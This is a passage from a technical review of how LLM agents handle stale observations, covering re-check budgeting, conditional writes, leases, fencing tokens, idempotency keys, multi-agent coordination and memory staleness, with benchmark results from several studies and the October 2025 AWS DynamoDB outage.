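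Wu and colleagues also tested a filter that could see the true state and hid every stale note from the agent. Overall success was only 53.8 percent, because the agent still lacked the correct values, which a re-check would have supplied.

Age alone was a poor guide. When ERRAND ranked notes only by age, success fell by 6.6 points, though with three runs the margin of error just includes zero. When it gave equal weight to evidence that confirmed a note and evidence that contradicted it, success fell by 13 points. With a smaller model, ERRAND's lead over eager checking on the same budget shrank from 10 points to 2.

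### What makes a belief worth checking

EnvProbe, which Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, introduced, uses a simpler method. At each step, the agent gives every belief about its environment a score between 0 and 1 on each of four signals:

- how important the belief is to the task
- how directly the next action depends on it
- its estimated staleness, meaning the estimated number of steps since the agent last verified it, divided by ten and capped at 1
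- how uncertain the agent reports being about it

EnvProbe adds up the four scores for each belief. If the highest total exceeds a threshold and the agent has checks left, the agent checks the belief with that total instead of taking its next action.

Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In an environment where tools depend on one another, 43.1 percent of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3 percent for an agent that checked at regular intervals. They then removed signals from the score to find out which ones mattered:

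| Score | Beliefs correct at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All four signals | 43.1% | |
| Without task importance | 27.1% | −15.9 points |
| Without dependency | 31.0% | −12.1 points |
| Without estimated staleness | 40.5% | −2.6 points |
| Without reported uncertainty | 48.8% | +5.8 points |
| Only importance and dependency | 49.1% | +6.0 points |

Task importance and dependency mattered most. Estimated staleness added 2.6 points to the full score, but made almost no difference once reported uncertainty was removed (48.8 percent with staleness and 49.1 without). This result is weak evidence about the age rules above, because EnvProbe counts ten steps as the same age for every belief, however quickly the underlying fact changes.

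Including the agent's reported uncertainty made its final beliefs less accurate, perhaps because models are often confident when they are wrong. But removing it reduced task success from 20.5 percent to 8.2 percent. An agent can make its beliefs more accurate overall and still do worse at its task, since each check uses a step and many of the corrected beliefs may not matter to the task.

In this environment, none of EnvProbe's checks counted as correcting a wrong belief, which Song and Cai attribute to limitations in their scoring. It is therefore unclear how the checks produced the improvement.

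In two environments with moving objects and changing routes, EnvProbe's lead over regular checking was smaller, at 34.1 percent to 30.3 percent. An agent that never checked scored 38.7 percent, higher than both EnvProbe and an agent that could see which of its beliefs were wrong (36.4 percent). These figures may come from different sets of runs, because the agent that checked according to its own uncertainty scored 35.2 percent in one comparison and 30.3 percent in another, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even so, they don't support the paper's general claim that checking makes beliefs more accurate than not checking.

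### Why a crawler may skip the fastest-changing pages

Search engines had to choose what to recheck long before language-model agents did. A *crawler*, the program that revisits web pages to keep a search engine's copies up to date, can make only so many visits a day. Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, proved that visiting every page equally often keeps the copies fresher than visiting the fastest-changing pages most often.

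They give an example with five pages and a total of five visits a day. The table shows how to divide the visits for two different goals, keeping as many copies as possible up to date on average, and minimizing how long copies have been out of date:

| Changes per day | Visits per day for the most up-to-date copies | Visits per day for the least time out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.84 |
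| 2 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.09 |

For the first goal, the crawler should never visit the page that changes five times a day. A new copy of that page stays correct for less than five hours on average, compared with a day for the slowest page, so visiting a slower page instead adds more up-to-date time. By the paper's formula, this plan keeps an average of 37 percent of copies up to date, compared with 36.5 percent for equal visits and 32 percent for visits in proportion to the change rate.

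Under the second goal, the best approach is almost the opposite, which is to visit the fastest-changing page slightly more often than the others, because a copy that is no longer refreshed becomes more and more out of date.

The advice to skip fast-changing pages does not apply to an agent that is about to act. The crawler's benefit comes from the whole period during which a copy stays correct, but an agent needs a reading to be correct only when its action takes effect. Suppose a price changes five times a day and an agent will place an order at 15:00. A reading from 09:00 has a 29 percent chance of still holding, and one from 14:59 has a 99.7 percent chance. If a wrong price would be expensive, this fact is among those most worth checking, even though the new reading will soon be stale again. (The price can still change in the last minute, which is a problem for the next section.)

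The first goal also treats all pages as equally important. Avrachenkov and colleagues describe a 2003 version of the model that gave more weight to frequently requested pages. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) lets the crawler use imperfect signs that a page has changed. Both are closer to an agent's situation, but a page's general popularity still doesn't indicate how much a particular decision depends on it.

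The crawler's result does apply when an agent updates its stored notes in spare time, without knowing which ones it will need. The agent should then focus on facts that will stay correct for a while, and read fast-changing ones only when a task requires them. ERRAND's formula similarly gives more weight to answers that should remain useful for longer.

A record of past changes may not be enough to choose which notes to update. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 entries in a public registry of tools for AI agents over 89 days. An entry whose description had changed before was nearly five times as likely to change again. But only 5 percent of entries had changed before, so checking the 5 percent with the most past changes would have caught only about 20 percent of later changes to known entries, and none of the changes to newly added ones.

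Bharti recommends re-examining an entry whenever the *hash* of its description changes, and checking the whole registry periodically. A hash is a short code that software calculates from the text. Like an ETag, it changes when the content changes.

### Wording an answer based on an old reading

When an agent can't re-check an observation, or can't justify the resources a re-check would take, it can report the old reading with its age so that the user can judge whether it is recent enough. The user often knows better than the agent how serious a mistake would be. For example, this morning's stock count may be enough for a user who is only curious, but one who is about to send a truck can ask for a new count.

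Like a good tool output, the answer should give the clock time when the state was true at its source, since the user may read the message later or forward it. It should also use a verb that describes the observation, as in "the warehouse counted 142 pumps", because "there are 142 pumps" is a claim about the present. If Copilot had written that a vaccine trial was under way in 2006, readers would have noticed the problem at once.

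The agent should also make clear whether it has tried to check:

| Situation | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The agent has not re-checked | "The warehouse counted 142 pumps at 08:10 today. I haven't checked since, and at the usual rate of sales about 70 would be left by now." |
| The re-check failed | "I couldn't reach the stock system at 13:00. The last count, at 08:10, was 142." |
| The age is unknown | "The stock system lists 142 pumps but doesn't give the time of the count." |
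| The re-check succeeded | "The warehouse had 37 pumps at 13:00." |

Telling a customer how old a count is and which way it has probably moved is more useful than a general warning that "this information may be out of date". If an agent attached a general warning to every answer, users would soon learn to ignore it. The agent can leave the age out for a fact that hardly ever changes, such as the Earth's radius.

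If the user could easily prevent a mistake by supplying a fact, the agent should ask for that fact directly. "Is 12 Mill Lane still your address?" is easier to answer correctly than "Shall I go ahead?", because a user who doesn't know that the agent is using an old address might say yes to the second question.

Stating the age of an observation is enough when the agent is answering a question, but not when it is acting on the observation. If the agent reserves 100 pumps based on the morning's count, the order system will process the reservation the same way whatever caveat the agent gives the customer. And when a check takes a second and costs almost nothing, the agent should do it rather than leave it to the customer.

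## Guarding against change between the check and the action

A re-check tells an agent what was true a moment ago, but the state can change again before the agent's action takes effect. Suppose the wholesaler runs two agents, A and B, on a day when the warehouse has 120 pumps:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Agent A reads the stock: 120 pumps |
| 10:00:02 | Agent B reads the stock: 120 pumps |
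| 10:00:06 | B reserves 60 for its customer |
| 10:00:09 | A reserves 100 for its customer |

Both agents checked the stock and got correct readings, yet the company has promised 160 pumps. Its records may not show the problem. If each agent writes back the total it calculated, B sets the stock to 60 and A then sets it to 20, which erases B's reservation. Database engineers call this a *lost update*. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same error in programming, where two agents improve different functions in one file and the second to save overwrites the first one's work.

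Systems engineers call the general problem *time of check to time of use*, or TOCTOU. It is worse for language-model agents than for ordinary programs because, as Yang and colleagues point out, inference may take seconds or minutes between a read and a write that each take milliseconds. Checking closer to the action shortens the gap but can't remove it.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services depend on. Late on October 19, 2025, programs in its Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB's network address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a freshness check whose result had gone out of date.

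The addresses came from a *plan*, a list of the machines that should receive traffic for each of DynamoDB's endpoints (the names that programs connect to). One program, the Planner, regularly produced new plans. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put them into effect. Before an Enactor started on a plan, it checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through the endpoints one by one. On that night:

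1. The first Enactor checked its plan, began work and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The first Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check from the start no longer held.
4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This deleted the plan that the first Enactor had just put in place.

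The endpoint lost all its addresses, and no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. DynamoDB's errors lasted almost three hours, and the effects on other services continued until the following afternoon.

Each Enactor updated an endpoint in a single transaction, which kept two plans from getting mixed. But it compared the plans' ages only once, at the start. If every update had carried the condition "only if the plan in place is older than this one", the endpoint would have rejected the old plan however late it arrived. The clean-up needed a condition too, because it checked the plan's age and not whether an endpoint was using it.

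### Conditional writes

A *conditional write* is a change that the system accepts only if the state is still the version the agent read. The system compares and writes in one step, so nothing can change in between. In a database, agent A's reservation might look like this:

```sql
UPDATE stock
SET available = 20, version = 9
WHERE item = 'pump' AND version = 8;
```

Both agents read version 8. B's reservation arrives first and moves the record to version 9. A's request then matches no record and changes nothing, so A has to read the stock again. On the web, a client can send an `If-Match` header containing the ETag of the version it read, and the server replies "412 Precondition Failed" if the content has changed.

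Refusing a write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it guarantees that no agent overwrites a version it hasn't seen. This check adds almost no work when there is no conflict, but after a refusal the agent must redo whatever depended on the old reading. The guarantee holds only if every program and person who changes the record also changes its version number.

A version check refuses harmless changes along with harmful ones. If a colleague corrects a spelling mistake in the pump's description, the version changes even though the stock doesn't. The agent can instead state the condition that matters:

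```sql
UPDATE stock
SET available = available - 100
WHERE item = 'pump' AND available >= 100;
```

This request still succeeds if somebody has bought five pumps in the meantime, and it fails if fewer than 100 are left.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of condition on 16 operations, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. They used a real database and had another program make a change just before the agent's write. Some of these changes made the action unsafe and others didn't matter.

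| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that stopped the action | Actions safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Write only if the version is the same | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Write only if the relevant facts still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

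A separate check was useless here because the change always came after it. The lock did best because it made the other program wait until the agent had finished.

In a second test, other programs made changes at random times. Writing after 0.3 seconds of simulated thinking, without checking for changes first, was unsafe in 66 percent of attempts in one of the busiest settings. Checking after the thinking and then writing immediately was unsafe in at most 0.2 percent of attempts in any setting, because few changes fell between the check and the write. Checking just before writing therefore prevents most errors under ordinary conditions, and a conditional write prevents the rest.

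A condition on the facts protects only against the dangers it checks for. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, and the unsafe action went through every time. In one case, a job started using a file just before an agent deleted it. The database recorded the use in a different table, so neither the file's record nor its version had changed. The researchers added a search of that table to the delete command, but the check still failed whenever the two programs' work overlapped, because the search could miss a use that the other program was still recording. The deletion became safe once both programs had to lock the file's record first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds.

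The software around the model should keep the version number, since a model may copy it wrongly. In 43.7 percent of its requests, Phi-4-mini, a small open model, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown. In 14.7 percent of its decisions, the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the check passed and the unsafe write went through. This never happened when the software supplied the number.

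A refused agent may simply try again, and the wording of the refusal affects how often. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models in 1,839 cases where no retry was safe:

| What the agent received after the refusal | Agents that tried again |
|---|---|
| "The version changed", with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| "The version changed", with the current record | 26.6% |
| "A precondition failed", with the current record | 5.2% |
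| The condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% |

The database would have refused these retries as well, so the better message mainly saves wasted attempts.

An action can also depend on records that the agent read but did not change. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of agents that work on separate documents but share a description of a database. One agent reads that the database is PostgreSQL and starts writing a script for it. Another agent then changes the description to SQLite. A version check on the script would pass, because no other agent has changed it.

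S-Bus is a program that sits between agents and their shared documents. It logs which version of each document an agent has fetched, and blocks the agent from saving its work if any of those documents has changed since. In a test on planning data pipelines, 590 of 639 saves were based on an outdated view without this check, compared with none of 638 with it. The log covers only what agents fetch through S-Bus, so it doesn't protect against outdated facts that reach an agent another way.

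Preventing lost updates does not make agents agree. When all the agents in Khan's tests wrote to one shared text, the result contradicted itself in 100 percent of runs with S-Bus and in 85.6 percent without it. S-Bus preserved every agent's contribution, including conflicting ones.

### Locks, leases and fencing tokens

An agent can *lock* a record before reading it, so that no other agent can change the record until it releases the lock. If A locks the pump record at 10:00:00, B has to wait until A has made its reservation and released the lock. B then reads 20. A's reading can't go stale while it holds the lock, however long A thinks.

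This makes B wait, and it works only if every program that can change the stock respects the lock. Agents that need several locks can also block each other. If A has locked the pumps and needs the hoses, while B has locked the hoses and needs the pumps, neither can continue. This is a *deadlock*, and one of them has to give up its lock and start again.

If A crashes while holding the lock, B could wait forever. A *lease* avoids this by expiring after a fixed time. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. Until the lease expires, the server blocks any change to the file that the holder hasn't approved, so the holder can use its copy without checking whether the file has changed. A web cache's freshness lifetime doesn't guarantee this, because the original can change before the lifetime ends.

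If A has a 30-second lease on the pump record and crashes, B waits 30 seconds at most. A shorter lease would reduce that wait, but A would have to renew it more often. A's clock and the server's clock must run at nearly the same speed, or A may treat its lease as valid after the server has ended it.

Renewing leases can itself cause problems, as it did during the AWS outage. The system that manages Amazon's virtual servers holds a lease on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases expired while the database was down. When DynamoDB recovered, there were so many leases to re-establish that they timed out before the system could finish. Engineers took another three hours to restore them all.

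A lease also can't stop a slow agent from acting after the lease expires. Suppose A's model takes 45 seconds to respond. A's 30-second lease runs out, B takes a new one and reserves 60 pumps, and then A sends its own reservation. A could check its lease just before sending, but the lease might expire between that check and the write.

A *fencing token* solves this. It is a number that goes up each time the lock service grants a lease, and is unrelated to the text tokens a language model processes. A's lease comes with number 33 and B's with number 34, and each agent sends its number with its requests. The stock system keeps the highest number it has received and refuses anything lower, so it rejects A's late reservation. Each DynamoDB endpoint could have used plan numbers in the same way.

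Fencing tokens add little overhead, but the stock system has to check them. It also has to receive the token for B's new lease, number 34, before A's late write arrives, or it will accept that write. B should therefore send its token with its first read as well as with its write.

### Requests that time out after succeeding

Sometimes an agent doesn't know whether its own action worked. Suppose A asks to reserve 100 pumps and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, or the system may have reserved the pumps but failed to get its reply back to A. If B takes over A's work and sends the request again, the customer may end up with 200 pumps reserved.

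An *idempotency key* is a label for one intended action. The system stores the key along with the action's result. A creates the key "order-812-reserve" and saves it with the order before sending its request. When B sends the same request with the same key, the system returns the first result instead of making a second reservation. This guarantees at most one reservation per key if the system supports keys and keeps them longer than a retry might take.

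Both agents must use the same key for the same intention. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) calculate the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its content and a period of time. With that method, B would get a different key from A because its ID is different, and A would get a new key if it retried in the next time period. A key based on the order avoids both problems.

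A version condition also prevents the second reservation, since the first one changes the version. But B can't tell from the refusal whether A's request or somebody else's caused the change, so B has to look for the reservation.

Checking whether an action took effect before retrying it is also the best option when a system doesn't support idempotency keys. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call this *verify-before-retry*. They tested it, together with idempotency keys, on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulation where tools could time out after succeeding, show their changes late or complete only part of an action. The agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, or record an invoice. Each result comes from 25 runs.

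At the highest fault rate, an agent that simply retried produced duplicate effects in 72 percent of the customer runs and 76 percent of the invoice runs. With the new method, both figures fell to 20 percent. Checking can't prevent every duplicate, because a system may show changes late, as an overloaded read replica does.

Most of the benefit came from looking rather than retrying. In a separate comparison, an agent that looked but never retried completed about 80 percent of its tasks and produced duplicates in about 20 percent of runs. One that looked and then retried if necessary completed about 72 percent, with duplicates in about 28 percent. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't support retrying quickly. An agent that finds no trace of its reservation could wait and look again, or report that the outcome is unknown.

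### When several agents share the same state

Database engineers designed locks and version checks for transactions that take milliseconds. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why these work poorly for agents. An agent's task may last minutes or hours, and an agent tends to read far more than it needs, such as a whole folder or a list of every running service. If it locks everything it reads, it blocks other agents for most of that time. If it works without locks and checks for changes at the end, a single conflict can force it to start again and redo all its reasoning.

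Their main example comes from a live cluster of machines that runs a hotel booking application. Agent A has to find and repair every service that is running a faulty version of its program. Agent B has to make a trial copy of one of these services, called geo, using the same version as the original. The events went as follows:

1. A lists the services and finds three faulty ones, including geo.
2. B reads geo's version, which is still the faulty one.
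3. B creates the trial copy with the faulty version.
4. A repairs the three services on its list, which doesn't include the new copy.

Both agents report success, but the trial copy has the faulty version and will later serve real customers. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version. Giving each agent its own objects to change would not have helped, because A and B never changed the same object.

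CoAgent, the software Lyu and colleagues built, lets both agents work at once and repairs conflicts as they occur. It first fixes an order, here A before B, and aims for the result the agents would have produced by working in that order. It records what each tool call reads and writes. When A repairs geo, CoAgent notifies B, which had read the old version. B decides whether the change matters to its task and redoes only the steps that depended on it. In this case, B read geo's version again and corrected its copy with one command, and the rest of its work remained valid.

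Notifications go only from earlier agents in the order to later ones. Without this rule, two agents could keep correcting their work in response to each other's corrections and never finish.

When changes take effect in the wrong order and a notification isn't enough, CoAgent undoes them and applies them again in the right order. Before making a change, each tool saves whatever it would need to reverse it. Payments and emails can't be reversed, so CoAgent holds them back until every earlier agent has finished.

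Lyu and colleagues ran the same task in five ways:

| Method | Time | Version of the trial copy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Correct |
| Both at once, without coordination | 31.8 seconds | Faulty |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | Correct |
| Check at the end, restart after a conflict | 63.7 seconds | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Correct |

With locks, the two agents deadlocked and B had to start again. With a check at the end, B lost about 32 seconds of work because it had started by reading the whole cluster, so all of A's repairs counted as conflicts.

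The researchers then tested ten pairs of tasks, with ten runs each. Without coordination, only 13 percent of runs gave a correct result. Compared with running the agents one after the other, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast, came within about 5 percent of the accuracy and used 15 percent more tokens. Locks saved almost no time. Restarting after conflicts was slower than running the agents one after the other and used 83 percent more tokens.

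The researchers designed every pair to conflict, which is the worst case for locks and restarts. CoAgent also relies on the model to recognize which changes matter, and in five of the 100 runs the notified agent got this wrong. Every action must go through a tool that declares what it reads and writes, so an agent can't use an ordinary command line freely.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, is more favorable to locking. In a workflow in which three agents passed along a support ticket, 33 percent of sessions without protection included work based on a stale reading. Locks reduced this to zero. A check at commit, when the agent saves its work, reduced it to 3 percent. It missed some cases because the version tested didn't check agents that passed on what they had read without writing anything. Khan recommends locks where wasting a model call is worse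 than missing a chance to collaborate on the contested item. An agent that can't get a lock could stop before calling the model, while one that fails a check at commit has already called it.

Khan's own cost figures weaken this advice. The software in the experiment called the model even when an agent had failed to get a lock, so it never made the expected saving. In the ticket workflow, locking raised the cost per session by 62 percent with GPT-4o and by 124 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it made little difference in two other workflows. Checking at commit time cost about the same as no protection, although a more sensitive comparison showed an increase of about 8 percent in one workflow.

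When Khan deliberately created more conflicts, checking at commit became expensive because each refused write required roughly one extra model call. Locking used no extra tokens but made the agents wait. The choice depends on how often agents conflict and how much work a refusal wastes. If a task costs $2 in model calls and one in 20 attempts fails the check, restarting adds about 10 cents per task. If half the attempts fail, restarting adds $2 on average, because repeated attempts can fail too, and waiting for a lock may well be cheaper.

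An agent can often get most of the benefit of both by thinking without a lock and taking one only for the final read and write, as the locking method did in the timed test by Zheng and colleagues. Ordinary code has to make the final comparison, because a call to the model would hold the lock for seconds.

### When the interface offers no conditional write

Many interfaces don't let an agent specify that an action should go through only if nothing has changed since its last check. A web page accepts a click whatever has changed since the agent last looked at it, and an older business system may overwrite whatever data it holds. In these cases, the agent can only shorten the time between the check and the action, check the result, and prefer actions it can undo.

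The survivor function from earlier shows how much a shorter gap reduces the risk. If a fact changes every ten minutes on average, the chance that it changes during a ten-second gap is 1.7 percent. For a gap of a tenth of a second, it is 0.02 percent. An agent that takes 1,000 such actions a day would run into about 17 changes a day with the longer gap and one every six days with the shorter gap. This assumes that changes are unrelated to the agent's actions, which may be wrong when two agents act on the same alert at the same moment.

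The most effective way to shorten the gap is to run the action right after the check, without a model call in between. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, and judged that 56 of them contain a step that relies on an earlier reading. One of their defenses combines two tools that an agent would otherwise call in turn, so that the second runs immediately after the first. This reduced the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

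Their other defenses were less effective. Rewriting the user's request to encourage safer plans reduced the number of plans with a risky gap only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls found 25 percent of the risky sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14 percent of those in the agent's own plans. With all three defenses, the share of completed runs that contained a risky gap fell from 12 percent to 8 percent. If these percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the number of such runs fell from about eight to five. These are runs in which a change could have caused an error, whether or not one did. The tests used only GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

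Web pages are particularly troublesome for agents because the pages keep changing after they load. An advertisement may appear where a link was, a price may refresh, or a login code may expire. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. All ten agents acted on outdated pages, and seven failed in every case. The other three choose buttons and links by their identity in the page's code rather than their position on the screen, so they coped when the layout moved but still acted on old prices and expired codes.

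Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI. While the model generates its next action, code in the browser records changes to the page's text, structure and layout. If the record contains a change just before the agent acts, the code cancels the action and alerts the user.

The agent acted on an outdated page in all 14 cases without the check, but never did so in ten runs of each case with it. The check left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action, compared with around ten seconds of thinking, and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A prompt warning to be careful about page updates made no difference because it did not shorten the time between looking and clicking.

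These results show that the agent stopped, not that it completed its task. Every test page also changed in a way that mattered, so the tests could not show how often the check would interrupt an agent unnecessarily. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other changing parts of a page can trigger the check. A narrower check, such as one that compares only the price, the item and the button before a purchase, would interrupt less often. The researchers also suggest that browsers could accept a click with a condition, such as the button's identity and position, which would give web pages a form of conditional write.

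After acting, the agent can read the state again to see whether the action had the intended effect. It should look at more than the total, because after the lost update at the start of this section, the stock figure of 20 is what A expected. Only the list of reservations would show that 160 pumps had been promised. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether the outcome matches the intention, but this requires another observation and another model call at each step, and the model may judge the same outcome differently on different runs.

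Checking afterwards is useful only if the agent can still correct the mistake, so it should do the reversible part of an action first. It can save an email as a draft, move a file to the trash or place a temporary hold on the pumps before confirming the sale. When it reverses an action, it should also preserve any changes made since. To cancel its reservation, for example, A should have the system add 100 to the current stock figure, because setting the figure back to 120 would erase any later sales.

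Temporary holds can prevent two agents from selling the same pumps. Suppose B places a hold on 60 pumps and A then places one on 100. Each agent reads the list of holds after placing its own, and releases its hold if the stock left after earlier holds can't cover it. A placed its hold second, so the list it reads must include B's, and A releases its own hold before promising anything to its customer. This works only if the list records the order of the holds, both agents follow the rule, and neither reads the list from a cache.

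## Keeping context and memory in line with their sources

A conditional write can stop an agent from acting on a stale reading, but it doesn't remove the reading from the agent's context. Suppose the stock system refuses agent A's reservation because another agent has sold half the pumps. A's context will still contain the line "120 pumps in stock" at every later step. If A also saved the figure as a note, the note will still say 120 next week. Neither copy will update when the stock changes unless a developer links it to the stock system.

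In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found more work on collecting and retrieving that information than on correcting or removing it. They warn that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence simply because the memory search ranks it higher.

### Expiry and invalidation

Software can discard a copy after a fixed time, as a web cache does, or invalidate it when the source changes.

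Expiry needs only a clock, so it works with any source, but it wastes readings. Suppose a price changes every 10 hours on average and the software rereads it every hour. About 90 percent of the readings find nothing new, and the agent's copy is still wrong about 5 percent of the time. Rereading every half hour would roughly halve the time the copy is wrong, but double the number of readings.

With invalidation, the software would need only 2.4 messages a day, and the copy would be wrong only until each message arrived. But something has to notice every change, and the software has to know which copies came from which source. If a change goes unnoticed, the wrong copy stays in use indefinitely and looks just like a correct one.

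Software can combine invalidation with expiry, as *Tool Cache Agent* did, so that a stored result eventually expires even if invalidation misses a change. Files in a folder that the agent's own software manages are easy to watch, but other people's web pages usually aren't, so for those the agent has to rely on expiry or on budgeted re-checks like ERRAND's.

### Repairing the context

Concord, the system that Liu and colleagues built, applies invalidation to an agent's context. It works in three steps:

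1. When a tool output enters the context, Concord records its source, its version and the part of the source it covers. For a file, the version is a hash of the contents.
2. When a source changes, Concord looks up every output that came from it, including outputs held by other agents. If an agent read lines 1 to 40 and somebody edits line 300, the reading stays valid.
3. Concord then refreshes the affected output, adds a warning to it, removes it from the context or makes the agent read the source again. The developer chooses which.

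In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, Concord's response depended on the size of the edit. If the text stayed the same length and no more than about a fifth of it changed, Concord corrected the old output in place. In the earlier shop configuration example, the context would show a free-shipping threshold of 50 instead of 100. After a larger edit, Concord removed the output and told the agent to read the file again.

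To test it, the researchers built ConcordBench from 40 HotpotQA questions. They stored the Wikipedia articles as files and altered a fact that the answer depended on, such as a date or a name. The benchmark restored the original sentence as soon as the agent read the altered one, so an agent that relied on its first reading would give the wrong answer.

They compared Concord with two simpler methods. One added an alert that the file had been modified. The other offered a *diff*, a list of the old and new text side by side, and blocked the agent from answering until it had looked at the latest one. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40, and the tokens that Claude Sonnet 5 used:

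| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens (Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 | 590,000 |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 | 610,000 |
| Required diff | 36 | 31 | 38 | 1,079,000 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 503,000 |
| Files never altered | 40 | 40 | 40 | 285,000 |

The alert often failed because the agent didn't follow it up. When GLM 5.2 read a file again after an alert, it answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases. When it didn't, it was right in only 6 of 22, although in 14 of those the alert appeared only when the agent was already trying to answer. (Software can also show the agent the current value at the moment it decides, as EnvOS did in tests that a later section describes.)

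Concord's perfect scores come from favorable conditions. The benchmark made all the edits itself, and the prototype detects only edits made through one editing tool. It would miss a change that a colleague made in a text editor. The test therefore measured how well Concord repairs the context after it detects a change, and nobody has measured how many changes it would detect in ordinary use. As in the earlier HotpotQA experiment, the model may also have known the true facts from training, which would make recovery easier with every method.

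The token counts may understate the cost too. Many providers charge less for the opening text that a request shares with the previous one, and correcting an early tool output loses that discount for everything after it.

### How coding agents handle changed files

Coding agents in everyday use mostly check for changes when they try to edit a file. In November 2025, a change to the code editor Zed called *Fix stale edits* made an agent's edit fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. Like the version checks in the previous section, this one also blocked edits after harmless changes. Zed later relaxed the rule to allow an edit as long as the text it replaces hasn't changed.

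Anthropic describes a similar rule in the current documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. To make an edit, the agent supplies the exact text to replace and the new text. If the file has changed since the agent read it, the edit can still go ahead as long as the old text matches the current file exactly and unambiguously and the software can read the file without asking for permission. The result then includes a note that the file contains other changes, so the agent can reread it before making edits that depend on them. In any other case, the agent has to read the file first.

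A small coding agent called minacode gets a short hash of the content of each line it reads. When it later edits a line, it uses the hash to confirm that the line hasn't changed.

Matching the old text checks that the words being replaced haven't changed, but the edit may depend on other parts of the file. Suppose an agent reads a shop's settings, which give prices in dollars. Somebody then switches the currency at the top of the file to yen, and the agent raises the shipping fee from 5 to 6. The line with the fee still matches, so the edit succeeds, and customers now pay six yen for shipping instead of six dollars. A notice about other changes would reach the agent only after the edit.

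OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to a coding model from earlier in 2026, recommends a prompt that tells the model never to revert changes it didn't make unless the user asks. Under this prompt, the model should carefully read and work with changes in files it has recently worked on, and ignore changes in unrelated files. If unexpected changes appear while it is working, it should stop and ask the user what to do. These instructions address the risk that an agent will "repair" a file that has changed since the agent read it, and destroy a colleague's work. They depend on the model noticing the change and following the prompt, whereas the checks in Zed and Claude Code run as ordinary code.

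A check that runs when an agent edits a file doesn't help if the agent only answers a question. The agent that gave a customer the old free-shipping threshold never tried to change the file, so the check would not have run. Claude Code has a tool that can watch a folder and report changes, but the agent has to start it, and each watch lasts five minutes by default and 30 at most.

### Memories that later events undo

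A memory about a person is harder to keep current than a copy of a file, because no version number changes when the person's circumstances do. *STALE*, the benchmark behind the Seattle and Austin case, contains 400 scenarios in which a user mentions something that implies an earlier memory is out of date, without saying so directly.

A later remark may concern the same fact as an earlier one, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. It may also concern something else. If a user who cycles to work every day says months later that they broke a leg playing basketball, an assistant should no longer suggest cycling, even though the user didn't mention it.

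The benchmark hides both remarks in long conversation histories and asks three kinds of question. The best model it tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave these shares of correct answers:

| What the question does | Example | Later remark concerns the same fact | Later remark concerns another fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old fact | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old fact | The user cycles every day, so plan the bike's maintenance. | 30% | 14% |
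| Needs the current fact | Suggest a commute for this week. | 71% | 55% |

Its overall score was 55.2 percent. The model usually recognized that a fact had changed when asked about it, but often went along with a user who assumed it hadn't. The open model Qwen3.5-27B showed the same weakness. When the remark concerned the same fact, it recognized 76 percent of changes when asked directly, used the new fact in 39 percent of the practical requests, and rejected only 4 percent of the false assumptions. Stronger models released since then may do better.

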